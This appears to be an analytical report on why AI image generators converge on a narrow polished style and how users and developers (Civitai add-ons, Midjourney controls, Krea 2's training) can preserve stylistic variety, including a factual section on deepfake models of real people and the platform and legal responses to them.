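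Many users of open models also suppress unattractive pictures. At least nine of the 30 most downloaded add-ons are negative embeddings, small files that act as an invented word in the negative prompt and push pictures away from common faults. The most popular, EasyNegative, had 594,253 downloads, and another is called unaestheticXL. People with full control over their generators often choose the same polish that companies build in, but they can remove the file when they want a rough picture.

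Results narrow further when people word their prompts in similar ways. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) links repetitive prompts to less varied pictures. It sorted 10,036 descriptive phrases from January 2024 into 78 topics, including painting styles, medieval themes, several kinds of sexual content, and a group of phrases around "masterpiece", a word people add hoping for a better picture.

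The way people make LoRAs probably contributes too. Training one requires captions, which most people generate with a program. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the program for about 11,000 popular files. More than 70% of these matched vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image site whose tags describe sexual acts in detail but include few terms for nature or art history. Another 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, whose vocabulary covers artists, mediums and art movements. A LoRA can learn a style without a word for it, but the user then has no precise way to ask for that style or to separate it from the subject.

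These findings describe what is popular, which is a poor guide to the range of styles that open models cover together. If only 1% of the files on Civitai were for unusual styles, that would still be about 2,300 files. None of these studies counted how many styles the whole collection covers. The evidence supports the claim that open models as a group can be very varied, but it doesn't show that most of their users get varied pictures.

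### The cost of searching

With more than 230,000 files to choose from, users can't usefully try them at random, so what they find depends on the site's labels and rankings. Civitai lets users reward creators with a virtual currency called Buzz and vote for models to feature. Wagner and Cetinic argue that this favours sensational content. Creators may also add popular tags to make their files easier to find. Even add-ons that mainly change the drawing style often carry tags such as "female".

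The labels on individual files are unreliable as well. Many LoRAs have a trigger word that users put in the prompt to activate them. *What Lurks Within* found that many of these words are invented strings and often have little to do with the pictures they produce. In the hypothetical example above, the user would therefore have to download models one by one to find the right one, instead of finding it directly in the catalogue.

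Finding a good picture takes work with a central model too. The LessWrong post describes using between 5 and 20 rounds of four pictures in Midjourney for something quick, and sometimes hundreds for a picture that matters. But each round takes seconds and requires no installation. Another commenter there regretted that few people make full use of open models such as Flux for custom work.

### Why some open weights are hard to retrain

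Published weights differ in how well they respond to further training. Some companies release only a distilled version of a model, and distillation can build guidance into the network. For example, suppose each prediction is a single number, and the model predicts 2 without the prompt and 3 with it. Guidance at strength 4 gives 2 + 4 × (3 − 2) = 6, and a distilled model learns to output 6 directly.

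Ordinary training aims at the unexaggerated value, which is 3. Training the distilled model on charcoal sketches therefore teaches it what charcoal looks like, but also teaches it to undo its built-in guidance, which makes pictures weaker and less faithful to the prompt. Models that work in very few steps have a similar problem. They have learned to make large jumps from noise to picture, and ordinary training can damage that ability because it teaches small steps.

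Heavy preference tuning can also make a style harder to restore. Raising a style from 1% of the output to 50% means multiplying its odds by 99. If tuning has reduced the style to one picture in a million, the factor is about a million. Further training may still achieve this, but it has to change the model more, which puts the model's other abilities at greater risk.

The preference for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits this explanation, since its developers released it without heavy preference tuning or distillation. At least 20 of the 30 most downloaded add-ons were made for it. However, it also runs on modest hardware, and older add-ons have had more time to collect downloads. If most published models are polished end products, having many of them does not guarantee a wide range of outputs.

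### Unusual styles in current central models

Companies have made their generators easier to steer but publish few measurements of style. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes the model as "better at reflecting visual styles" and less likely to drift from a requested look as instructions become more specific, but gives no figures for either claim.

Some obstacles come from company policy. In *how to make better ai art with current models*, a user compared Midjourney v7, GPT-5 and Google's Nano Banana. Midjourney had the widest range of attractive styles and accepted requests for pictures "in the style of" a named artist, but often got details wrong. GPT-5 followed instructions best, but its pictures were less artistic and it refused requests that named an artist. Nano Banana came in between. These are one user's impressions of systems that have since been replaced.

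Google's generator, Nano Banana, seems to favour photographs unless the user says otherwise. Willison reports that the programmer Max Woolf asked it to draw its own instructions as refrigerator magnets. The garbled text appeared to require a photograph whenever the prompt named no style, and to forbid words such as "breathtaking", "stunning" and "Artstation" in rewritten prompts. If that is accurate, the service deliberately reduces default variety before the network generates an image, which may help explain how Nano Banana handled explicit requests for ugly pictures so well. The ban on hype words could also make some pictures less glossy.

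Google has since added ways to specify a look. *Introducing Nano Banana 3 and a fresh new image experience in Gemini* (Trono and Manzari, 2026) announces style packs. The new version also supports custom styles that users can share, and it can make up to ten images at once, according to *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026). Making more images per request helps a little with rare styles. If a style appears in 0.5% of images, the chance of seeing it at least once rises from about 2% with four images to about 5% with ten.

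Midjourney gives users the most direct control over the house style. Midjourney's *Version* lists "stylize", "chaos" and "weird" settings, and a Raw mode that removes the default styling. To get away from the usual look, commenters on the LessWrong post recommend lowering "stylize" below its default of 100 or raising "weird" above zero. Low "stylize" values can make pictures less coherent.

Midjourney's defaults are still moving towards polish. Its *Version 8.2* promises "bold, sophisticated, edgy" images and far fewer low-quality ones. The community release notes *v8.1... 😍😍* (2026) describe version 8.1 as balanced more towards aesthetics than the alpha release, "at a small cost" to following the prompt. That alpha was apparently version 8.0, which Midjourney later withdrew. If so, users who preferred the version that followed prompts more closely lost it within months, and no setting is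 certain to reproduce it.

### Sexual images of real people and children

People can add a classmate's face to an open model as freely as they can add a charcoal style. *Deepfakes on Demand* found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Wagner and Cetinic, using Civitai's labels, counted 33,804 add-ons of this kind, or 15% of all add-ons on the site.

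They identified 8,243 of the people. Actors were the most common group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The method worked only for people with a public record, so it missed private individuals, who may find it hardest to get abusive pictures removed.

One of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai was called Nudify XL, a reference to altering photographs so that the people in them appear undressed, though not every add-on of this kind is for making sexual images. Civitai prohibited explicit pictures of real people on its pages, but it could not control what users made after downloading a file.

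Wagner and Cetinic found "loli" or "shota", terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, in the training captions of about 5.6% of the popular files whose captions they could read. These widely used files were therefore trained on such material, or on images that a captioning program took for it. Captioning programs assign these tags automatically, using vocabulary from an anime site, so the figure does not show how many files can produce realistic abuse images.

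Researchers cannot safely check a suspect model by running it, because the output could be illegal. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) therefore develops a way to assess what a model specialises in without producing pictures. It tested the method on real LoRA files from Civitai, including 1,000 chosen at random from the site's general-audience version, and separated those made for adult content from the rest. A reliable method of this kind would let a site screen files before publishing them and leave unusual but harmless styles alone.

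### How hosts, payment firms and lawmakers responded

In May 2025, a payment company stopped processing card payments for Civitai, and the site banned all models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the ban mainly as compliance with regulation and barely acknowledged an ethical problem. Access to the site from the United Kingdom is now restricted. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

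These measures make abusive models harder to find and to profit from, but they cannot remove copies that people already have. Wagner and Cetinic cite an investigation that traced about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, whose rules also prohibit sexual images made without consent. Copies saved on private computers also keep these models available whatever a company decides, just as they keep old painting styles available.

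Restrictions on a whole site also affect people who use it for other purposes. A painter in Britain who loses access to Civitai can still run any LoRA already downloaded, but no longer has the main catalogue for finding new ones. Bans on particular kinds of model, such as those of real people, narrow the range of styles much less, because a model can draw a grim or blurred portrait without using a specific real person's likeness.

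### The case for central provision

A company that runs its own generator can check every request and be held responsible for the results. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The stronger of its two models would have shown the user an unsafe picture in 1.09% of cases, and in 0.52% of the cases meant to produce sexual content. These rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. A downloaded model can have no comparable figure, because its user can switch the checks off.

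OpenAI also attaches information about a picture's origin to the file and adds an invisible watermark, which helps others recognise the picture as AI-generated. It suspends some accounts when it detects repeated attempts to misuse the system for biological harm. When the company finds a gap in its safeguards or a filter that blocks harmless pictures, it can correct the service for everyone at once. Someone who publishes a model's weights can release a better version but can't make people switch to it.

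Central models are also easier to use. OpenAI has added templates for common formats such as posters, and a tool that turns a user's rough drawing into a finished picture. Midjourney says in its *Alpha Changelog* (2026) that it aims to make control more intuitive without removing any that users already have. For someone without a powerful computer, a model that can produce 70 styles from a written prompt may be more useful than 90 styles spread over ten downloads.

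The main risk of a central model is that one company's decision about taste reaches every user on the same day. Competition between companies reduces this risk as long as their tastes differ.

### Who can get a lost style back

Step 5 of the argument is that users cannot easily recover a style once developers have suppressed it. This is true for only some users.

Someone who types short prompts into ChatGPT or Gemini can first try naming the style they want. This is enough if the model has lost variety only in its default outputs, which Nano Banana's results suggest is often the case. If the model overrides the request, the user can do little except switch services, and may not realise that a rougher picture was possible.

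Midjourney subscribers who are willing to learn the settings are better off, because they can use raw mode, low "stylize" values or older versions to get a less polished picture, for as long as the company keeps these options.

A business whose product depends on the look of one central model is in the weakest position. It may have only three months to reproduce that look in a successor, which may not be capable of it. The business has good reason to prefer downloaded weights, even less capable ones, because it can keep them unchanged.

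People who can run open models but do not train them can often find a LoRA for the style they want. Searching for one is difficult, especially when few others want that style, because sites choose what to show based on popularity.

For people who can train a LoRA themselves, step 5 is mostly false. They can supply the few dozen example pictures and the suitable graphics card they need, but someone else has to provide a base model that has not been tuned or distilled too heavily.

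## Ways to keep the range without giving up quality

Most ways of recovering a lost style leave the work to the user, but developers can also try to avoid losing it. The best-documented attempt is Krea 2, from June 2026. Lee and colleagues write that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks, and they designed Krea 2 for people who want to explore styles. It still competed on quality, reaching the top ten on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. But the leaderboard does not test range, and the technical report includes no measurements of range.

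### Looser filters and narrower ones

Filtering by aesthetic score can remove deliberately blurred images, so Lee and colleagues used the scores in pretraining only to drop extremely poor images, and did not show the model high-scoring images more often. They also argue for keeping undesirable images if the caption describes them accurately. A model that has learned what "overexposed" means can produce overexposed images on request, or avoid them when the word is in a negative prompt.

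Whether a model can train on flawed images without producing flaws by default depends on the captions. If a blurred photograph is captioned only "a dog", the model learns to sometimes give people blur when they type "a dog". When the caption mentions the blur, the model can learn to reserve it for prompts that mention it too.

Krea replaced part of the general filtering with filters for particular faults. When an early model kept producing flat backgrounds and odd borders, the team looked for the training images responsible. They measured each image's colour variety and its share of pure black or white pixels, and trained small classifiers to recognise the fault. Such filters probably spare more styles than a strict aesthetic cut-off, but they can still remove images in some styles, such as minimalist posters with flat backgrounds or woodcuts that are almost entirely black and white. Another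 of Krea's filters removed extreme textures and noise, which could include very grainy photographs. The report does not list the styles these filters reduced.

The team checked more carefully for the loss of named things. They took the top 90% of English Wikipedia articles, ranked by how other articles link to them, and discarded subjects that nobody could depict. They then searched their captions for the remaining concepts, about 5 million in all. When they selected images for midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they favoured those with rare concepts in their captions. A second search confirmed that no concept had disappeared completely. A developer could run the same kind of search for "charcoal", "woodcut" and "motion blur" after every filter with little effort, though it would miss styles that the captions do not name.

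Lee and colleagues also kept AI-generated pictures out of pretraining, because even a small proportion biased the model's output. That should keep the model from inheriting other generators' default look, but Krea lists synthetic data among its training material, so later stages may have used some.

These measures all protect the range of styles a model can produce, but someone who types a short prompt benefits only if the later stages of training leave the extra styles in the default output.

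### Separate rewards for taste, obedience and errors

Krea's final stage of tuning combines a reward for general appeal with more specific ones. To score prompt-following, a judge model checks the picture against a list of requirements drawn from the prompt. For "a blurry, badly lit snapshot of a dog", the list might be a dog, blur and bad lighting, and a glossy portrait of a dog would meet only one of the three.

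Whether a penalty for missed requirements is enough to offset the appeal reward depends on their weights. For example, a glossy portrait might earn 2 more points for appeal than a faithful snapshot but miss two of the prompt's requirements. If each miss subtracts 0.5 points, the portrait still scores 1 point higher overall. If each subtracts 1.5, the snapshot scores 1 point higher. Lee and colleagues do not publish their reward weights, but the appeal reward was the main one. DanceFlux's reward for matching the prompt was not enough to keep it following prompts.

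A separate reward for avoiding errors could in principle let a developer put less weight on beauty without getting more malformed faces. When Krea optimised only for appeal and prompt-following, the model could produce pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General-purpose judge models often missed these faults, so the team trained a model to detect them. The detector would need testing on Expressionist portraits and other deliberately distorted figures, which it might mistake for errors.

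Krea's choice of training prompts could work against rare styles. The team started with prompts covering many styles, then dropped or played down those that were consistently too hard or produced pictures with similar scores. This saves computation, because the training learns from score differences among pictures made from the same prompt. But if a model has nearly stopped making rough drawings, every picture for a "rough drawing" prompt may come out equally glossy and score about the same. The prompt would then drop out of training, even though it could have shown that the model was losing the style.

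Separate rewards mainly help people who describe what they want. The prompt "a dog" sets only one requirement, which almost every picture meets, so the rest of the image depends on general appeal.

### Rewarding variety in the prompt expander

Krea also trained a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short prompt into a long description before it reaches the generator. In the first stage of training, another language model shortened detailed captions into casual requests, and the expander learned to turn those requests back into detailed captions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded expansions that led to good pictures and stayed faithful to the request.

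An expander trained like this can settle on one safe style that always scores well. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues added a reward for differences between the pictures in a group, measured using embeddings from DINOv3, an image-recognition network. They briefly tried reducing this reward during training, but the pictures quickly became less varied once it was too small, so the researchers kept it active throughout.

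An invented example shows why the change can be sudden. One expander always adds soft golden light, and its pictures average 8 for quality and 0.1 for variety. Another adds something different each time, and its pictures average 7.5 and 0.6. If the total reward is quality + w × variety, the varied expander scores higher only when w is above 1. Lowering w from 2 to 1.1 does not change which expander scores higher, but lowering it to 0.9 does.

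The expander is the only one of Krea's remedies aimed at someone who types a few words and does nothing else. It only helps with styles the generator can still produce. The variety reward shares the Vendi score's weakness of counting differences in pose as well as style, and the evidence for keeping it is one company's description of its own training, without figures. Krea says users of its website can also set how much the pictures in a batch vary.

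### Publishing a raw checkpoint

Krea published the weights of both Raw, the model before its final tuning, and Turbo, the tuned and distilled version. Krea calls Raw "diverse and highly malleable" and recommends training LoRAs on it, then using them with Turbo. This avoids the difficulty of retraining a distilled model.

Krea advises against using Raw for everyday pictures. The recommended settings are 52 steps with guidance for Raw and 8 steps without guidance for Turbo. Guidance normally requires two predictions per step, so Raw needs 104 predictions and Turbo needs 8, which means Raw takes 13 times as much computation for a picture of the same size. Raw's pictures are also smaller, up to about 1,000 pixels across compared with about 2,000 for Turbo.

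Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) likewise announces a base model for fine-tuning alongside a distilled one for fast use. Publishing FLUX.1 Krea also kept it available after Krea retired it from its website.

A raw checkpoint mostly helps people who train models and people who use the add-ons they make. It doesn't directly help a user who types a short prompt. It also makes retraining easier for everyone, including people who want to make abusive pictures.

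Developers can instead tune a model less, which also helps people who never train one themselves. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* describes a hosted version with "softer post-training" that produces rawer, more textured pictures and does especially well with motion blur, grain and low contrast. Large is also more than twice the size of the Medium version, so the lighter tuning may not be the cause. According to the description, Large beats Medium "at its best", which suggests that Large's results are less consistent.

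The claims about Raw are easy to test because the weights for both Raw and Turbo are public. A researcher could give both models Guo and colleagues' 300 prompts for ugly pictures, along with a set of short open prompts. Comparing the outputs would show how much tuning and distillation together reduce the model's ability to follow the ugly-picture prompts and its default variety on the open ones.

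Krea presents its next model, Krea 3, as an image editor for commercial work that changes only what the user asks for, in under eight seconds. Krea says the model's technical report is about fast, inexpensive editing. An editor takes much of its style from the picture it receives, so good results from Krea 3 would not show that Krea 2's methods preserve variety in pictures generated from text alone.

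### Midjourney's settings and style references

Midjourney lets users steer its output with pictures and personal profiles, as well as the raw, stylize, chaos and weird settings. Crosley confirms from the company's documentation that the current version, 8.2, supports all of these controls.

| Control | Effect | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Reduces automatic styling | One setting |
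| Stylize | Changes the strength of the styling | A number |
| Chaos | Makes the pictures for one prompt differ more | A number |
| Weird | Makes pictures more unusual | A number |
| Style reference | Copies the look of a picture | A picture or a style code |
| Moodboard | Combines the looks of several pictures | A set of pictures |
| Personalization | Shifts pictures towards the user's taste | Many choices between pictures |

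Chaos is the easiest way to get more variety from a short prompt, since the user only adds one number to it. Raw mode takes just as little effort. Geeky Gadgets describes an informal test of raw mode in version 8.1, in which one-word prompts such as "Chiaroscuro" gave results ranging from photorealistic to abstract and anime-like. Because the prompts differed, the test shows little about how much the pictures for a single prompt vary.

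Style references help with looks that are hard to put into words. In *Midjourney V8 is live on alpha*, Cooper explains that the system takes the palette, texture, lighting and medium from a picture without copying its subject. Users can also develop a style code by choosing pictures over several rounds. Most styles settle after 5 to 10 rounds and change little after 15. The user can then add the code to any prompt without repeating most of that work.

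A reference image can help a model follow a requested style even when it responds poorly to the style's name, but the user has to find a suitable picture first. Separating style from subject is also difficult. Lee and colleagues built a style-reference system for Krea 2 and found that one of its most common failures was copying the reference's subject along with its style. Their system lets users combine several references and set the strength of each.

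### Sliders for single attributes

Words are imprecise about degree. "Slightly dim" and "very dim" may produce nearly the same picture, or neither may have any effect. *AttriCtrl* (2025) replaces such words with a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute, including brightness, detail and realism.

To train the system, a program measures the attributes in existing pictures. Abstract attributes have no simple formula, so the program uses a network trained to match pictures with text to score how closely each picture fits a description of the attribute. A small added network then converts the score into an embedding, which the generator receives along with the prompt. The paper reports accurate control of single attributes and of several at once.

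Reward models tend to give lower scores to images with low brightness, detail or realism. A slider lets users request these traits without relying on how the model interprets a word. But it covers only the attributes its developer chose, and a dark picture is not necessarily bleak. The slider's measure of an attribute may also differ from what the user has in mind. If paintings score lowest for realism, someone who lowers realism to get a clumsy snapshot may get a painting.

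Users have to adjust sliders themselves, so sliders mainly help the model follow what users ask for. A service could also vary the sliders automatically, for example by making four pictures of "a dog" at four levels of brightness and detail. This would give users who write short prompts some variety at almost no cost.

### Tuning to one person's taste

Midjourney builds a personal profile from a user's choices between pairs of pictures. The pseudonymous writer gwern made 5,445 of these choices over about a week when version 6 was current. The profile helped gwern avoid what he calls the "Midjourney look", with its many colours and single centred figures, especially sexualised women. But gwern got very little from the choices after the first 400 or so.

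The main complaint was about how Midjourney chose the pairs. A pair might set a photograph of a swimsuit model against an abstract painting. A vote for the painting does not reveal whether the rater disliked swimsuits, photographs or something about that particular photograph. Other choices were too predictable to teach the system much. A choice provides 1 bit of information if the system assigns both answers equal probability, but only about 0.29 bits on average if it can already predict the answer with 95% confidence.

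gwern would rather have compared pictures that were alike except in style, chosen where the system was least certain, and guessed that 50 such comparisons might do more than 1,500 of the real ones. Many of the pictures were also malformed or repeated. Another participant in the discussion ranked about 2,000 pictures and disliked most of them too, but found that the resulting profile captured some key tastes surprisingly well. Both accounts are personal impressions of an old version.

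When rating pictures for a profile, gwern found it took effort not to pick the glossy, well-made and unoriginal one, particularly after many choices. Someone who rates quickly just to finish may therefore end up with a profile that produces much the same look as everyone else's.

Midjourney has since made profiles more important. Users must unlock one before using version 8.1, according to Prompt FAQs' *V8.1 Community Release Notes* (2026). Midjourney states that profiles from version 7 also work with 8.2. AlternativeTo's *Midjourney v8.2 boosts image creativity, personalization and project organization* (2026) reports that profiles in the newest version draw on a larger and better pool of pictures. This addresses part of gwern's complaint, but a better pool does not by itself produce more informative pairs.

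Crosley, in *Midjourney V8 Prompting*, quotes the company's advice to "lean heavily into personalization" and raise stylize as high as 1000. Crosley also argues that version 8 relies on the personalization profile more than on the prompt. If so, an illustrator who has spent months choosing delicate watercolours may struggle to get a harsh, ugly picture for one commission, because the system favours the illustrator's usual taste over the prompt.

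Researchers have tried to learn a person's taste from much less. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a model that takes pictures and text as input to turn a few of a user's choices into an embedding. The generator receives this embedding with the prompt, and DPO trains it to produce pictures that user would prefer. With as few as four examples from a new user, the tuned generator's pictures won 76% of comparisons with those of Stable Cascade, the generator it started from. This makes gwern's guess about 50 comparisons look reasonable, although the win rate measures fit to a user's taste, not variety.

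Personal tuning widens the range across a population because it avoids averaging people's ratings into a compromise, but each user's default may be as narrow as before. This approach suits people who type short prompts, because they do the tuning once and every later prompt benefits.

### Tuning for the best of several pictures

gwern also proposes changing what developers optimise. Instead of making the average picture win more votes, they could make the best picture out of n as good as possible.

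Suppose every picture from Model A rates 7 out of 10. Model B's pictures rate 4, except for one in twenty that rates 10. Model B's average is only 4.3, but someone who makes 100 pictures with it has a 99% chance of getting at least one 10. With only four pictures, the chance is 19% and the best one rates 5.1 on average, so Model A is the better choice.

The right n therefore depends on how people work. It is large for someone who makes a hundred pictures and keeps one, and small for someone who writes one short prompt and looks at a single batch. Even a small n gives a developer some reason to make the pictures in a batch differ, because four near-copies offer only one chance of pleasing the user.

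gwern acknowledges that a maximum is harder to optimise than an average, partly because the simplest version does not tell the training how to adjust the weights. Reinforcement learning offers a possible way round this. GRPO already makes a group of pictures for each prompt, so a developer could base the reward on the best one in the group. Unlike a reward for difference alone, this would give no credit for a melted face, since a bad picture never raises the maximum.
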